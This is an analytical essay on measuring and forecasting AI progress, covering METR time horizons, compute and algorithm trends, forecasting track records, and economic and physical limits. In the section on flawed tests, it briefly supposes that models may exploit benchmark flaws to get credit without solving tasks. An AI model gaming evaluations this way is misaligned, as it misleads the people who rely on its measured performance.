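Newer models can do almost all of METR's tasks, which makes their time horizons hard to estimate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was estimated at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model fails so few tasks that METR can't put a firm upper limit on what it can do. The longest tasks are also the least well measured. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set, METR had timed people on only five and estimated how long the rest would take.

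In its February 2026 progress report, METR called the enlarged task set nearly saturated. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon as at least 16 hours. The series therefore can't establish whether time horizons kept doubling every three months past 16 hours.

In November 2026, METR published a new set of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. For example, METR asked models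 to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Why progress sped up in 2024

The speed-up seems to have come from developers finding new ways to use compute. It didn't come from faster growth in chips, since Epoch AI's sales data show that the total computing power of AI chips sold was growing more slowly after 2023.

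OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. In 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated for Epoch AI that o1 had a compute-equivalent gain of about 10× over GPT-4o on three science and mathematics benchmarks, counting only compute in the main stage of training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* compares this gain with the gain from the transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

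A one-time tenfold gain in effective compute would explain a jump, and the jump seems to be about the right size. On Epoch AI's trend lines, reasoning models were 4.7 points ahead of other models in September 2024, or about nine months of progress at the older rate. If effective compute grew 15× a year, a tenfold gain would equal about ten months of growth. The match is rough because the index covers more than science and mathematics.

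Reasoning models also improved faster after the jump, which needs a separate, continuing cause, and reinforcement learning is a strong candidate. In this training, a model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Developers had previously used relatively little compute for this, so they could increase it quickly. They could also let models reason for longer on each problem. Epoch AI can't separate these causes because they arrived within a few months of one another. Better training data may have contributed too, since the retraining experiments suggest it had large effects on small models.

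The three measures that sped up concentrate on mathematics and programming. This fits reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on FrontierMath rose from about 10% to 25% between January and October 2025. They attribute such gains to reasoning models and note that developers achieved them largely without bigger training runs. Progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

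### GPT-5 and its training compute

GPT-5 is the clearest case of ability rising while training compute fell. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT generation was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI estimates that it used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
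|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 1–5 × 10²⁶ | 137.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 141.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |

The range for GPT-4.5 is calculated from Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, assuming the chips ran at 35% of peak speed. The figure for GPT-5 is also uncertain, with an interval of 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, so the drop from GPT-4.5 could be small or more than tenfold. The DeepSeek model scored 16 points higher than GPT-4 with about a fifth of the compute.

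Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model for GPT-5 so it could spend more on post-training. OpenAI probably still used more compute to develop GPT-5, including experiments, than it did for GPT-4.5. Its spending on research and development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it had learned to scale up post-training.

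AI ability may still follow its inputs if these are defined more broadly to include methods, experiments and compute used per answer. But outsiders have poor data on these inputs, so this broader claim is much harder to test. If an analyst can attribute any unexplained gain to unrecorded inputs, no rise in ability would count against the claim.

### Flawed tests and human comparisons

When METR revised its tasks for January 2026, it removed 15 of the original 170 and changed 53 more, so two fifths of a carefully built set needed correction. In most cases the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily get credit without solving the problem. Such flaws can make a model look better or worse than it is, and can distort a trend if newer models are better at exploiting them.

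The human baseline is also weak. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results depend on a small, biased sample of people from its own circle. If these people were unusually fast or slow by a constant factor, every time horizon would be wrong by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the bias differed between short and long tasks, which is possible because few people have attempted the long ones.

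A 50% success rate is also too low for much practical work. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at about four hours at an 80% success rate, compared with at least 16 hours at 50%. Witkin grants that the 80% time horizons have grown at a similar rate, so the choice of success rate affects the measured level of ability more than the trend.

His stronger objection is to the tasks themselves. A computer can score all of them, and none requires a model to work with other AI systems or people. Few penalise mistakes heavily or limit the resources a model can use. Lee similarly notes that in workplaces, goals change during a project and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

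### Success on real research tasks

OpenAI has published data on how often its models succeed at tasks its researchers give them, and Google has published a similar chart. Naam calculates that models reached 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusts for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

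He compares these figures with the time horizons that index scores would predict. Among models METR had tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with about every five-point rise in the index. Extending this relationship gives time horizons of roughly nine hours at OpenAI, 33 times as long as the real ones, and six hours at Google, 41 times as long.

Much of the gap may come from how the two sources measure human time. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to a task, and Naam notes that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference would reduce the gap to a factor of about three or four.

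The growth rate matters more for premise 3 than the size of the gap, because a constant gap would leave the trend intact. Naam read OpenAI's first data, from January to July 2026, as flat. In November, OpenAI published a longer series with a revised method, and he now finds growth from June to October, but much slower than METR's trend predicts. If he is right, benchmark scores have been rising faster than usefulness in research.

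The data can't settle this yet because they cover less than a year at one company, and the tasks were not fixed. As models improve, researchers may give them harder work, which would hold down the success rate even if the models were getting better at every kind of task. A fixed set of real tasks, repeated with each new model, would avoid this problem, but it would soon become another benchmark that developers could train for.

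## Forecasts from trends, checked against what happened

Premise 4 is that chips and algorithms will keep improving at roughly their past rates. Researchers can test this kind of reasoning with a hindcast, in which they make a forecast using only the data available at some past date and compare it with what followed.

### Hindcasts of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015) ran the most thorough test in *How predictable is technological progress?* They gathered yearly cost records for 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. Most of the records cover industrial chemicals, and only a handful electronics. They kept the 53 technologies whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

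In this forecasting model, costs follow a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount (the drift) plus a random shock whose effect lasts. If a shortage raises the price of solar panels by 20%, the next forecast starts from the higher price. Someone who fits a straight trend line instead expects the price to return to the line.

For each technology and each possible starting year, Farmer and Lafond averaged the five most recent yearly changes and extended that average up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts they could check.

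Simple extrapolation worked fairly well. The errors grew with time at about the rate the theory predicts. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant tendency to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few records were long enough to test this.

Some of the records contain clear trend breaks. Farmer and Lafond didn't model these breaks separately, but their forecast errors include the effects. They conclude that the breaks are neither large enough nor common enough to make forecasting useless.

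The selection of technologies makes this result look better than it should. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 using each technology's whole record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. A technology that got cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for ten would probably have failed their test, so its large forecast errors would be missing. The 13 excluded technologies include crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year in the data. Farmer and Lafond found similar results when they removed half of the technologies at random, but that check used only the 53 they had already selected.

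### How large the errors should be

The study also gives a formula for how far a forecast is likely to miss:

spread = *K* × √(*τ* + *τ*² / *m*)

*K* is the technology's yearly volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the logarithm of its cost. *τ* is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The spread is the standard deviation of the error in forecasting the logarithm of cost.

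The first term under the root, *τ*, comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second, *τ*²/*m*, comes from error in the estimated trend. It grows faster because any error in the growth rate adds to the forecast error every year. With ten past changes, shocks account for two thirds of the variance five years ahead and half of it ten years ahead. With only five, trend error accounts for 80% of the variance 20 years ahead.

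Faster-improving technologies were also less predictable.

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Volatility (*K*) |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 |
| Hard disks | 44% | 0.32 |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 36% | 0.38 |
| Solar modules | 10% | 0.15 |
| Milk (US) | 2% | 0.02 |

Across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also tended to fluctuate more. *K* was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement in logarithms, and this line explained 87% of the variation in *K*. Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to expect this, but they suggest that fast progress may amplify fluctuations, or that riskier investments in technology may bring higher returns.

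The data suggest that exponential improvement is common outside computing, and that computing stands out for how fast it improves. Bill Gates had claimed that such improvement is rare elsewhere, and blamed information technology for giving people unrealistic expectations. Because computing improves so fast, a forecast about it is less certain than one about a slower-improving product such as milk, even if both trends have held equally well.

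### A five-year forecast for chips

Suppose ten yearly changes in chips' performance per dollar show growth of 37% a year. This is between the 33% that Epoch AI found for the years up to 2021 and the 39% it found for the years up to 2023. We can calculate a five-year forecast as follows.

1. The yearly rate in logarithms is ln 1.37, or 0.315.
2. The cross-technology fit gives *K* = 0.02 + 0.76 × 0.315, or about 0.26.
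3. The spread is 0.26 × √(5 + 25/10), or about 0.71.
4. The median forecast is 1.37⁵, or about 4.8×.

Farmer and Lafond turn the spread into an interval using Student's *t*-distribution, which has thicker tails than the normal distribution to allow for uncertainty about *K*. With ten yearly changes, the 80% interval extends 1.38 times the spread on either side of the median, and the 95% interval extends 2.26 times.

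| Years ahead | Median | 80% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4× | 0.9–2.0× | 0.7–2.5× |
| 5 | 4.8× | 1.8–13× | 1–24× |
| 10 | 23× | 4.7–115× | 1.7–320× |

On the same trend, a dollar could plausibly buy anywhere from 2 to 13 times as much performance in five years as it does now. Growth has varied this much in the past. In the slowest decade after 1945 in Nordhaus's data, computing power per dollar grew 24% a year, or 2.9-fold in five years. In the fastest, it grew 110% a year, or 41-fold, which is outside even the 95% interval.

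The intervals should probably be wider still. Farmer and Lafond found that yearly changes are autocorrelated, meaning that an unusually good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it. When they ignored this, their formula predicted squared errors only about half as large as the actual ones. Setting the autocorrelation to 0.63 matched the errors well. With that setting, the five-year forecast has an 80% interval of about 1.3–17× and a 95% interval of about 0.6–39×. These intervals are approximate because the adjusted formula is less accurate for short records.

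On the other hand, the fitted *K* could be too high for chips. The fit gives transistors a *K* of about 0.40, but the measured value was 0.24.

A faster trend raises the median and widens the interval. At 49% a year, the recent rate in Epoch AI's sales data, the median after five years is 7.3× and the 80% interval is 2.2–25×. These figures again assume ten past changes and no autocorrelation.

The recent series covers only three years, though, which gives two yearly changes rather than ten. Farmer and Lafond's formula for the average squared error includes the factor (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), where *m* is the number of yearly changes. This factor is 1.3 for ten changes and 2 for five, and becomes infinite at three. Two changes are therefore too few to support a forecast interval of this kind. Putting *m* = 2 into the *t*-distribution anyway would give an 80% interval from about 0.1× to 470×.

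### Forecasts from production instead of time

All of these forecasts treat progress as a function of time. In 1936, Theodore Wright found that the cost of building aircraft fell by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled. This relationship is called Wright's law or the experience curve, and people often attribute it to manufacturers learning by making things.

The two approaches can imply very different futures if production starts to grow more slowly, because progress will slow if it depends on production but continue as before if it depends on time.

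Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six forecasting laws on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, closely followed by a steady exponential trend, which they call Moore's law. A formula combining the two fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Forecast error depended much more on the technology than on which of the remaining laws was used.

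Wright's law and Moore's law performed similarly because production in almost every case had also grown roughly exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every year and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs fall 20% a year, and the data look the same whether time or production is responsible. If cumulative production then starts to double only every two years, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall about 11% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 20%.

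Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, extended the error formula to Wright's law, tested it on 51 products, and found that Wright's law usually performs about as well as Moore's law. If production grows at a constant rate, the expected errors are identical. Wright's law does better when past production has fluctuated a lot, because forecasters can then see how costs respond to production, but production grew smoothly in most of their data.

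Their test assumed that future production was known, which gave Wright's law an advantage that real forecasters don't have. Forecasting chip prices in 2031 this way requires first forecasting chip production up to 2031. Lower prices can also increase production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond and colleagues mention an earlier study that found experience curves vastly better than time trends, but also research in which technologies improved greatly with little growth in production.

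These studies don't settle which law applies to AI chips. They also share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent tests would be.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil made forecasts that are now old enough to check. Both estimated how much computing a human brain does, then extended the trend in computing prices to predict when a $1,000 computer would match it.

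In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010 and $1,000 personal computers to reach it by 2030. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated 20,000 trillion operations a second, 2,000 times Moravec's figure, and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by 2019.

Epoch AI's sales data allow a rough check of Moravec's forecast. At the end of 2025, an average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations a second, or about 9 × 10¹⁰ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Moravec's $1,000 is worth about $2,700 after inflation, which buys about 24 times the speed he specified. According to the same data, chips at that price had already passed his speed by early 2023, at least seven years earlier than he forecast. Supercomputers passed that speed in the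 early 2000s.

The $1,000 in Kurzweil's forecast is worth about $1,900 today, which buys less than a hundredth of the computing speed he expected for 2019. If the speed per dollar of AI chips grows 49% a year, they would reach his forecast in the late 2030s. Gaming cards offer more operations per dollar, and using lower-precision numbers would also increase speed, but neither closes the gap.

Kurzweil mistakenly projected an unusually fast period of growth into the future. He believed that the doubling time of computing power per dollar was shrinking, from three years early in the twentieth century to about one year by the 1990s. He was about right for the 1990s, when Nordhaus's data also show a doubling in about a year. But doubling every year for 20 years would produce a millionfold gain, compared with a 300-fold gain at the 33% annual growth reported in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*.

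Moravec forecast the price of computing successfully, but knowing how much computing intelligence requires was much harder. He expected machines with human-level intelligence to follow once enough computing power was cheap. By his own estimate, supercomputers had enough in the early 2000s, and hardware for the price of a personal computer had enough by 2023, but nobody could run a program with human abilities on either.

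### "AI and Compute"

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, published *AI and Compute*. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5× a year. They warned that past trends can't show how long a trend will last, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident this one would end soon.

Growth in training compute slowed considerably. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. Longer records give similar rates. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* reported 4× to 5× a year from 2010 to May 2024, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives 4.1× a year since 2010.

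| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5× (OpenAI, 2012–2018) | 3.4 months | 200,000× |
| 5× (Epoch AI, since 2020) | 5.2 months | 3,100× |
| 4.1× (since 2010) | 5.9 months | 1,200× |

Someone who projected OpenAI's rate forward from 2020 would have expected training runs in 2025 to be about 65 times as large as the actual trend gave. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, one of the largest runs of 2025, cost around $500 million to train. At the same price per operation, a run 65 times its size would have cost more than $30 billion.

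Part of the early growth could happen only once. In the first years of OpenAI's record, most researchers trained models on one to eight GPUs, and moving to hundreds required new habits and software more than a huge budget. Growth after that depended much more on money.

But dismissing the trend in 2018 would have been a worse error. A forecaster who expected compute to grow only as fast as price-performance, at 33% a year, would have predicted a fourfold rise over five years, when it actually rose more than a thousandfold.

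### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors was the most detailed attempt to use these trends to forecast when developers would be able to afford enough compute to train an AI that could transform the economy, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Cotra estimated the required compute from comparisons with biology. These anchors included the computation done by a human brain and, at the high end, by all the animal brains in evolutionary history. She weighted the anchors, then projected how quickly effective compute would grow through higher spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

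Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews how Ajeya Cotra's forecasts turned out, using John Crox's comparison of her inputs with Epoch AI's later data. Spending and chip prices were close to what she forecast, but algorithmic progress was not.

| Yearly growth | Cotra's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Physical compute | 2.8× (implied) | 3.6× |
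| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

The implied 2.8× is the forecast growth in effective compute divided by 1.3. By this calculation, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall on a log scale. Most of the rest may come from longer training runs, which Cotra left out.

Cotra acknowledged that her estimate of algorithmic progress was weak, writing, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress of 1.3× a year, which implies a halving time of nearly 32 months.

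Her reasons for the adjustment were sensible. Researchers can directly optimise for a narrow test such as image classification, but nobody could do this for a transformative AI that didn't exist yet. Such a system might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. But even without the adjustment, she would have forecast only 1.7× a year, so most of the error came from relying on a single benchmark. Astral Codex Ten argues that image classification was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements, while the frontier had much more room for progress.

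The later figure of 3× a year is uncertain, as the wide intervals in the statistical studies show, and part of it may depend on growing compute budgets. That dependence wouldn't make the forecast any more accurate, because budgets did grow.

The forecast date for AGI depends heavily on the yearly growth rate. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, roughly the increase assumed in Astral Codex Ten. Developers would reach that level in about 22 years at 3.6× a year, and in about 12 years at 10.7×. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which allows for AI speeding up its own development, the median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

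*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, disagrees about the main error. It argues that the hard part was estimating how much compute AGI requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. At Cotra's growth rate, the requirement in the example above would have to be about 370,000 times lower to bring the date forward by ten years. An error that large is possible, since her anchors differed by many orders of magnitude.

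Nobody can check Cotra's date until AGI exists, though her inputs can already be checked against data. Reviewers who call the date too late are comparing it with current forecasts, which could also be wrong.

Some critics saw the problem early. The blogger Nostalgebraist mainly objected that Cotra's model depended on Moore's law continuing, but also noticed how little evidence supported its forecast of algorithmic progress. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than the model assumed. He also criticised Cotra for using single values for key inputs such as the halving time of compute prices, which made the model overconfident. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

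Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method. He expected researchers to find a new approach to AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. Reasoning models changed the trend in 2024, but Alexander doesn't think they amount to the new approach Yudkowsky expected.

### AI 2027 and the forecasting tournament

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, erred in the opposite direction from Cotra's forecast. In it, AI companies automate their own research, and AI then far surpasses human abilities within about a year. Alexander helped write it, so he isn't a neutral judge of slower forecasts.

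*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a follow-up by the same team in early 2026, scored the scenario's specific predictions for 2025. It found that the measures it could quantify had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, an event the scenario places two years after publication would happen after about three years.

This is a respectable result for such an aggressive forecast, but it tests only the easy part. The scenario's most dramatic claims are about the period after 2025, once AI does most of the research. The forecasters also graded their own work.

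Forecasters who expected less progress have predicted AI benchmark results less accurately. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports how the early results were scored. One question was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts put the probability at 8.6% and superforecasters at 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

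Participants also underestimated scores on three benchmarks, which tested mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Experts gave the actual results probabilities of 21% to 44%, and superforecasters gave them 7% to 20%. All four errors were in the same direction, which is harder to put down to bad luck than a single surprise at 2.3%. But the errors aren't independent, because better language models raised all of these scores at once.

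The tournament shows that experience in forecasting politics or economics doesn't guarantee good forecasts about AI. Superforecasters often start from how rarely large changes happen. This works well for most questions, but here it led them to expect a slowdown that didn't occur.

### Choosing how much history to use

Kurzweil's forecast and the misuse of *AI and Compute* both came from assuming that a short period of fast progress would continue. Cotra's algorithmic estimate and the tournament forecasts came from assuming that progress would soon slow, or that it was slower than the frontier data later showed. A forecaster who overcorrects for one of these errors will make the other.

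When Farmer and Lafond based forecasts on 4, 8, 12 or 16 past changes instead of always five, the errors shrank as they used more changes. So for most technologies, older data still improved the forecasts.

Epoch AI's chip series shows that a short record can mislead badly in either direction. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year up to mid-2024. Extending that rate to the end of 2025 would have given a gain of 9%, but Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply that a dollar then bought about 2.4 times as much performance as in mid-2024. Extending the later pace, a doubling each year, for five more years gives a 32-fold gain, which is above the 95% interval for the 37% trend.

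Long records can also mislead if the underlying rate has changed, since older data pull the forecast towards the old rate. This matters more for AI ability than for chips, because progress on several AI measures sped up in 2024. METR's time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. Over two years, the slower rate gives a 13-fold increase and the faster one nearly 300-fold. The data since 2024 cover too few years to estimate how reliable the faster rate is, so forecasters have to take both rates seriously.

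## What drives the trends, and what could slow or speed them

A trend lasts as long as its causes do. Training compute grew faster before 2018 than it does now, partly because researchers were still moving from a few GPUs to hundreds. Today's trends depend on AI companies hiring more researchers each year, buying more compute for them, and persuading customers and investors to pay for it. All of this could slow. But AI models have also begun to do some of the research, which could make progress faster.

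### Research effort

Economists relate research to progress with an idea-production equation. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a version that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *I*ᵃ / *A*ᵇ

*A* is the level of a technology, such as the number of components on a chip, *I* is research effort, and *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* sets how much adding researchers speeds up progress at any one time. The exponent *b* sets how quickly progress gets harder. If *b* is above zero, a team of fixed size makes ever smaller percentage gains as the technology advances.

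When effort grows at a steady rate, progress settles at a steady rate too:

growth of technology = *r* × growth of effort

Here *r* is *a* divided by *b*, and both growth rates are logarithmic.

Moore's law is the best-known case. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of components on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to *A dearth of ideas* (2020), a summary from the American Economic Association, density grew about 35% a year throughout, while research productivity fell 6.8% a year. Research effort must therefore have grown about 6.8% a year to keep the pace steady, which makes *r* about 5 (35 / 6.8).

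So each 1% rise in research effort eventually raised chip density by 5%. That is a much higher return than for productivity across the whole US economy, where Erdil and colleagues estimate an *r* of about 0.25.

If effort stopped growing, progress would continue but slow every year. The faster effort had been growing, the more quickly progress would slow. If *a* is 1, the number of years for the growth rate to halve is 1 divided by effort's earlier annual growth rate. For chips, that is 1 / 0.068, or about 15 years.

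AI research has relied on much faster growth in effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew 2× to 3× a year and the world's stock of AI chips 3.3× a year, and they assume that total research effort tripled each year. If algorithms also improved 3× a year, *r* is 1, and their rate of improvement would halve 11 months after effort stopped growing.

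| Years after effort stops growing | Growth per year, chip density | Growth per year, AI algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42× | 3× |
| 1 | 1.39× | 1.7× |
| 5 | 1.30× | 1.2× |
| 10 | 1.23× | 1.1× |

Over the first five years, algorithms would improve about 6.5-fold instead of 243-fold. The decline is more gradual if adding researchers makes each one less productive, because the lost growth in effort would then have contributed less. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, sets *a* at 0.4 for software, which lengthens the 11 months to 27.

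Research effort can't triple every year for long. A company with 1,000 researchers would need 243,000 after five years. Unless AI supplies the labour, this source of growth will weaken well before most physical limits matter.

These calculations depend on data that economists dispute. In the US productivity figures, effort and output rise so closely together that 67 yearly observations carry about as much information as three independent ones. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that the measured effort had no effect, and they think similar criticisms apply to the chip data. The result also depends on whose work counts as research. In a young field, the number of specialists grows much faster than the wider discipline, so counting only specialists gives a lower *r*.

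### Money and chips

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That is close to $40 billion a year. If spending kept growing 4× a year, it would reach $640 billion after two years and about $10 trillion after four, roughly a third of the current US economy. At OpenAI's slower growth rate of 3× a year, spending would still reach that level, but later.

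Growth this fast must therefore end within a few years, unless AI has made the economy far larger by then. Cunningham and colleagues describe this limit as running out of GDP. They also note that much of the money spent so far has come from investors rather than customers. AI companies' revenue has grown about 3× a year, with exceptions such as Anthropic. Investors can change their minds much faster than a factory can change its output, so a slowdown could come well before companies reach any economic limit.

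Chip supply is another limit. The computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. If that continues, the computing power of all existing chips will eventually grow at the same rate, however much money developers have. The largest training runs could then grow faster than that only by lasting longer or using a rising share of all chips. The memory shortage makes it hard for manufacturers to increase production faster.

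### Electricity and the limits of efficient chips

The compute in a training run equals the power it draws multiplied by the chips' efficiency and the run's length. If compute grows 5× a year while efficiency and run length each grow 1.4×, power has to grow 5 / (1.4 × 1.4), or about 2.6× a year, which is more than a hundredfold in five years. If runs stop getting longer, power has to grow 3.6× a year.

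*Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects a lower figure of 9 gigawatts for the leading machine of 2030, but that is still the output of about nine large nuclear reactors. If no single site has enough power, developers can split a training run between several sites, which spreads the demand over more of the grid without reducing it.

More efficient chips use less energy for the same computation, but physics limits how efficient they can become. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts and does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. If each operation erases a thousand bits, the minimum is 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation, and chips could in principle become about 250,000 times as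 efficient. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, reaching that limit would take about 37 years.

Ordinary circuits will reach their limits much sooner. Transistors need far more than the minimum energy to switch reliably, and chips also use energy to move numbers along wires. At an improvement rate of 40% a year, the further tenfold gain that Nvidia's Bill Dally expects would take about seven years.

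Engineers can save more energy by placing memory closer to the arithmetic circuits, or by running more silicon at lower speed and voltage, though the second approach costs more per operation. Reversible circuits, which avoid erasing information, could in theory use less energy than Landauer's minimum, but no AI chip in commercial use works this way. Better algorithms also save energy by reducing the number of operations a model needs.

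### If spending slows

In the worked example for effective compute, if growth in spending and run length fell from 3.4× to 1.2× a year, total growth would fall from 15× to about 5.4× a year (1.2 × 1.49 × 3). Effective compute would then double every five months instead of every three.

Algorithmic progress might slow as well, because some of the measured gains depend on scale. In the retraining experiments, progress was about 1.6× a year with compute held fixed. Forethought uses the same line of research to calculate a doubling time of about 13 months, or 1.9× a year.

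These rates can be roughly converted into ability. Cunningham and colleagues fitted a line to Epoch AI's data and found that a tenfold rise in compute goes with about 15 more points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Case | Training compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Index points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent rates | 5× | 3× | 15× | 18 |
| Training grows only as fast as chip sales | 2.5× | 3× | 7.5× | 13 |
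| Spending and run length grow 1.2× | 1.8× | 3× | 5.4× | 11 |
| Same, with algorithms at 1.9× | 1.8× | 1.9× | 3.4× | 8 |
| Same, with algorithms at 1.6× | 1.8× | 1.6× | 2.9× | 7 |

The first row is a little above the 14 to 16 points a year that Epoch AI has measured. In the last two rows, the index would rise at about its pre-2024 pace. Those rows are probably too pessimistic, because compute would still grow 1.8× a year and some scale-dependent gains would continue. The conversion to points is also rough, since models with more compute usually have better methods too.

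Researchers might also adapt to a slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past improvements favoured large runs because developers knew their runs would soon get larger. A developer with a fixed amount of compute would have more reason to look for methods that work well at that scale. Academic laboratories already do this to some extent.

Forethought points out an effect in the other direction, which is that more compute can lead researchers to ideas they would otherwise overlook. When a method's advantage grows with compute, it is easier to notice in larger experiments. Even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at the scale of today's models, but the difference might not show up in a small test. Slower growth in compute would mean fewer such discoveries.

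### The compute behind past discoveries

Researchers need compute to find better algorithms as well as to use them. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute it took to find 36 improvements in the main stage of training that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

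Many of the 36 improvements needed little compute. The work for the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs. Nine of the improvements needed almost no compute because they gave the same mathematical result by a faster route, though testing some of them took a lot of hardware.

Barnett then asked which of the improvements researchers could still have made under strict compute limits. If nobody could have used more compute than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2, about half of the improvements would still have been possible. A limit of eight H100s per team gives a similar result. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

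However, among improvements that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount required grew 2.53× a year (95% interval 1.86× to 3.38×). If that growth continued to 2028, the median requirement would be about 10²⁴ FLOP.

The counts leave out failed experiments and most of the later work of checking whether ideas held up in larger models. Those checks can matter a great deal. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many improvements look good at small scale but not at large scale. Barnett also gives every improvement equal weight, so his half of the improvements could account for much more or much less than half of the total gain.

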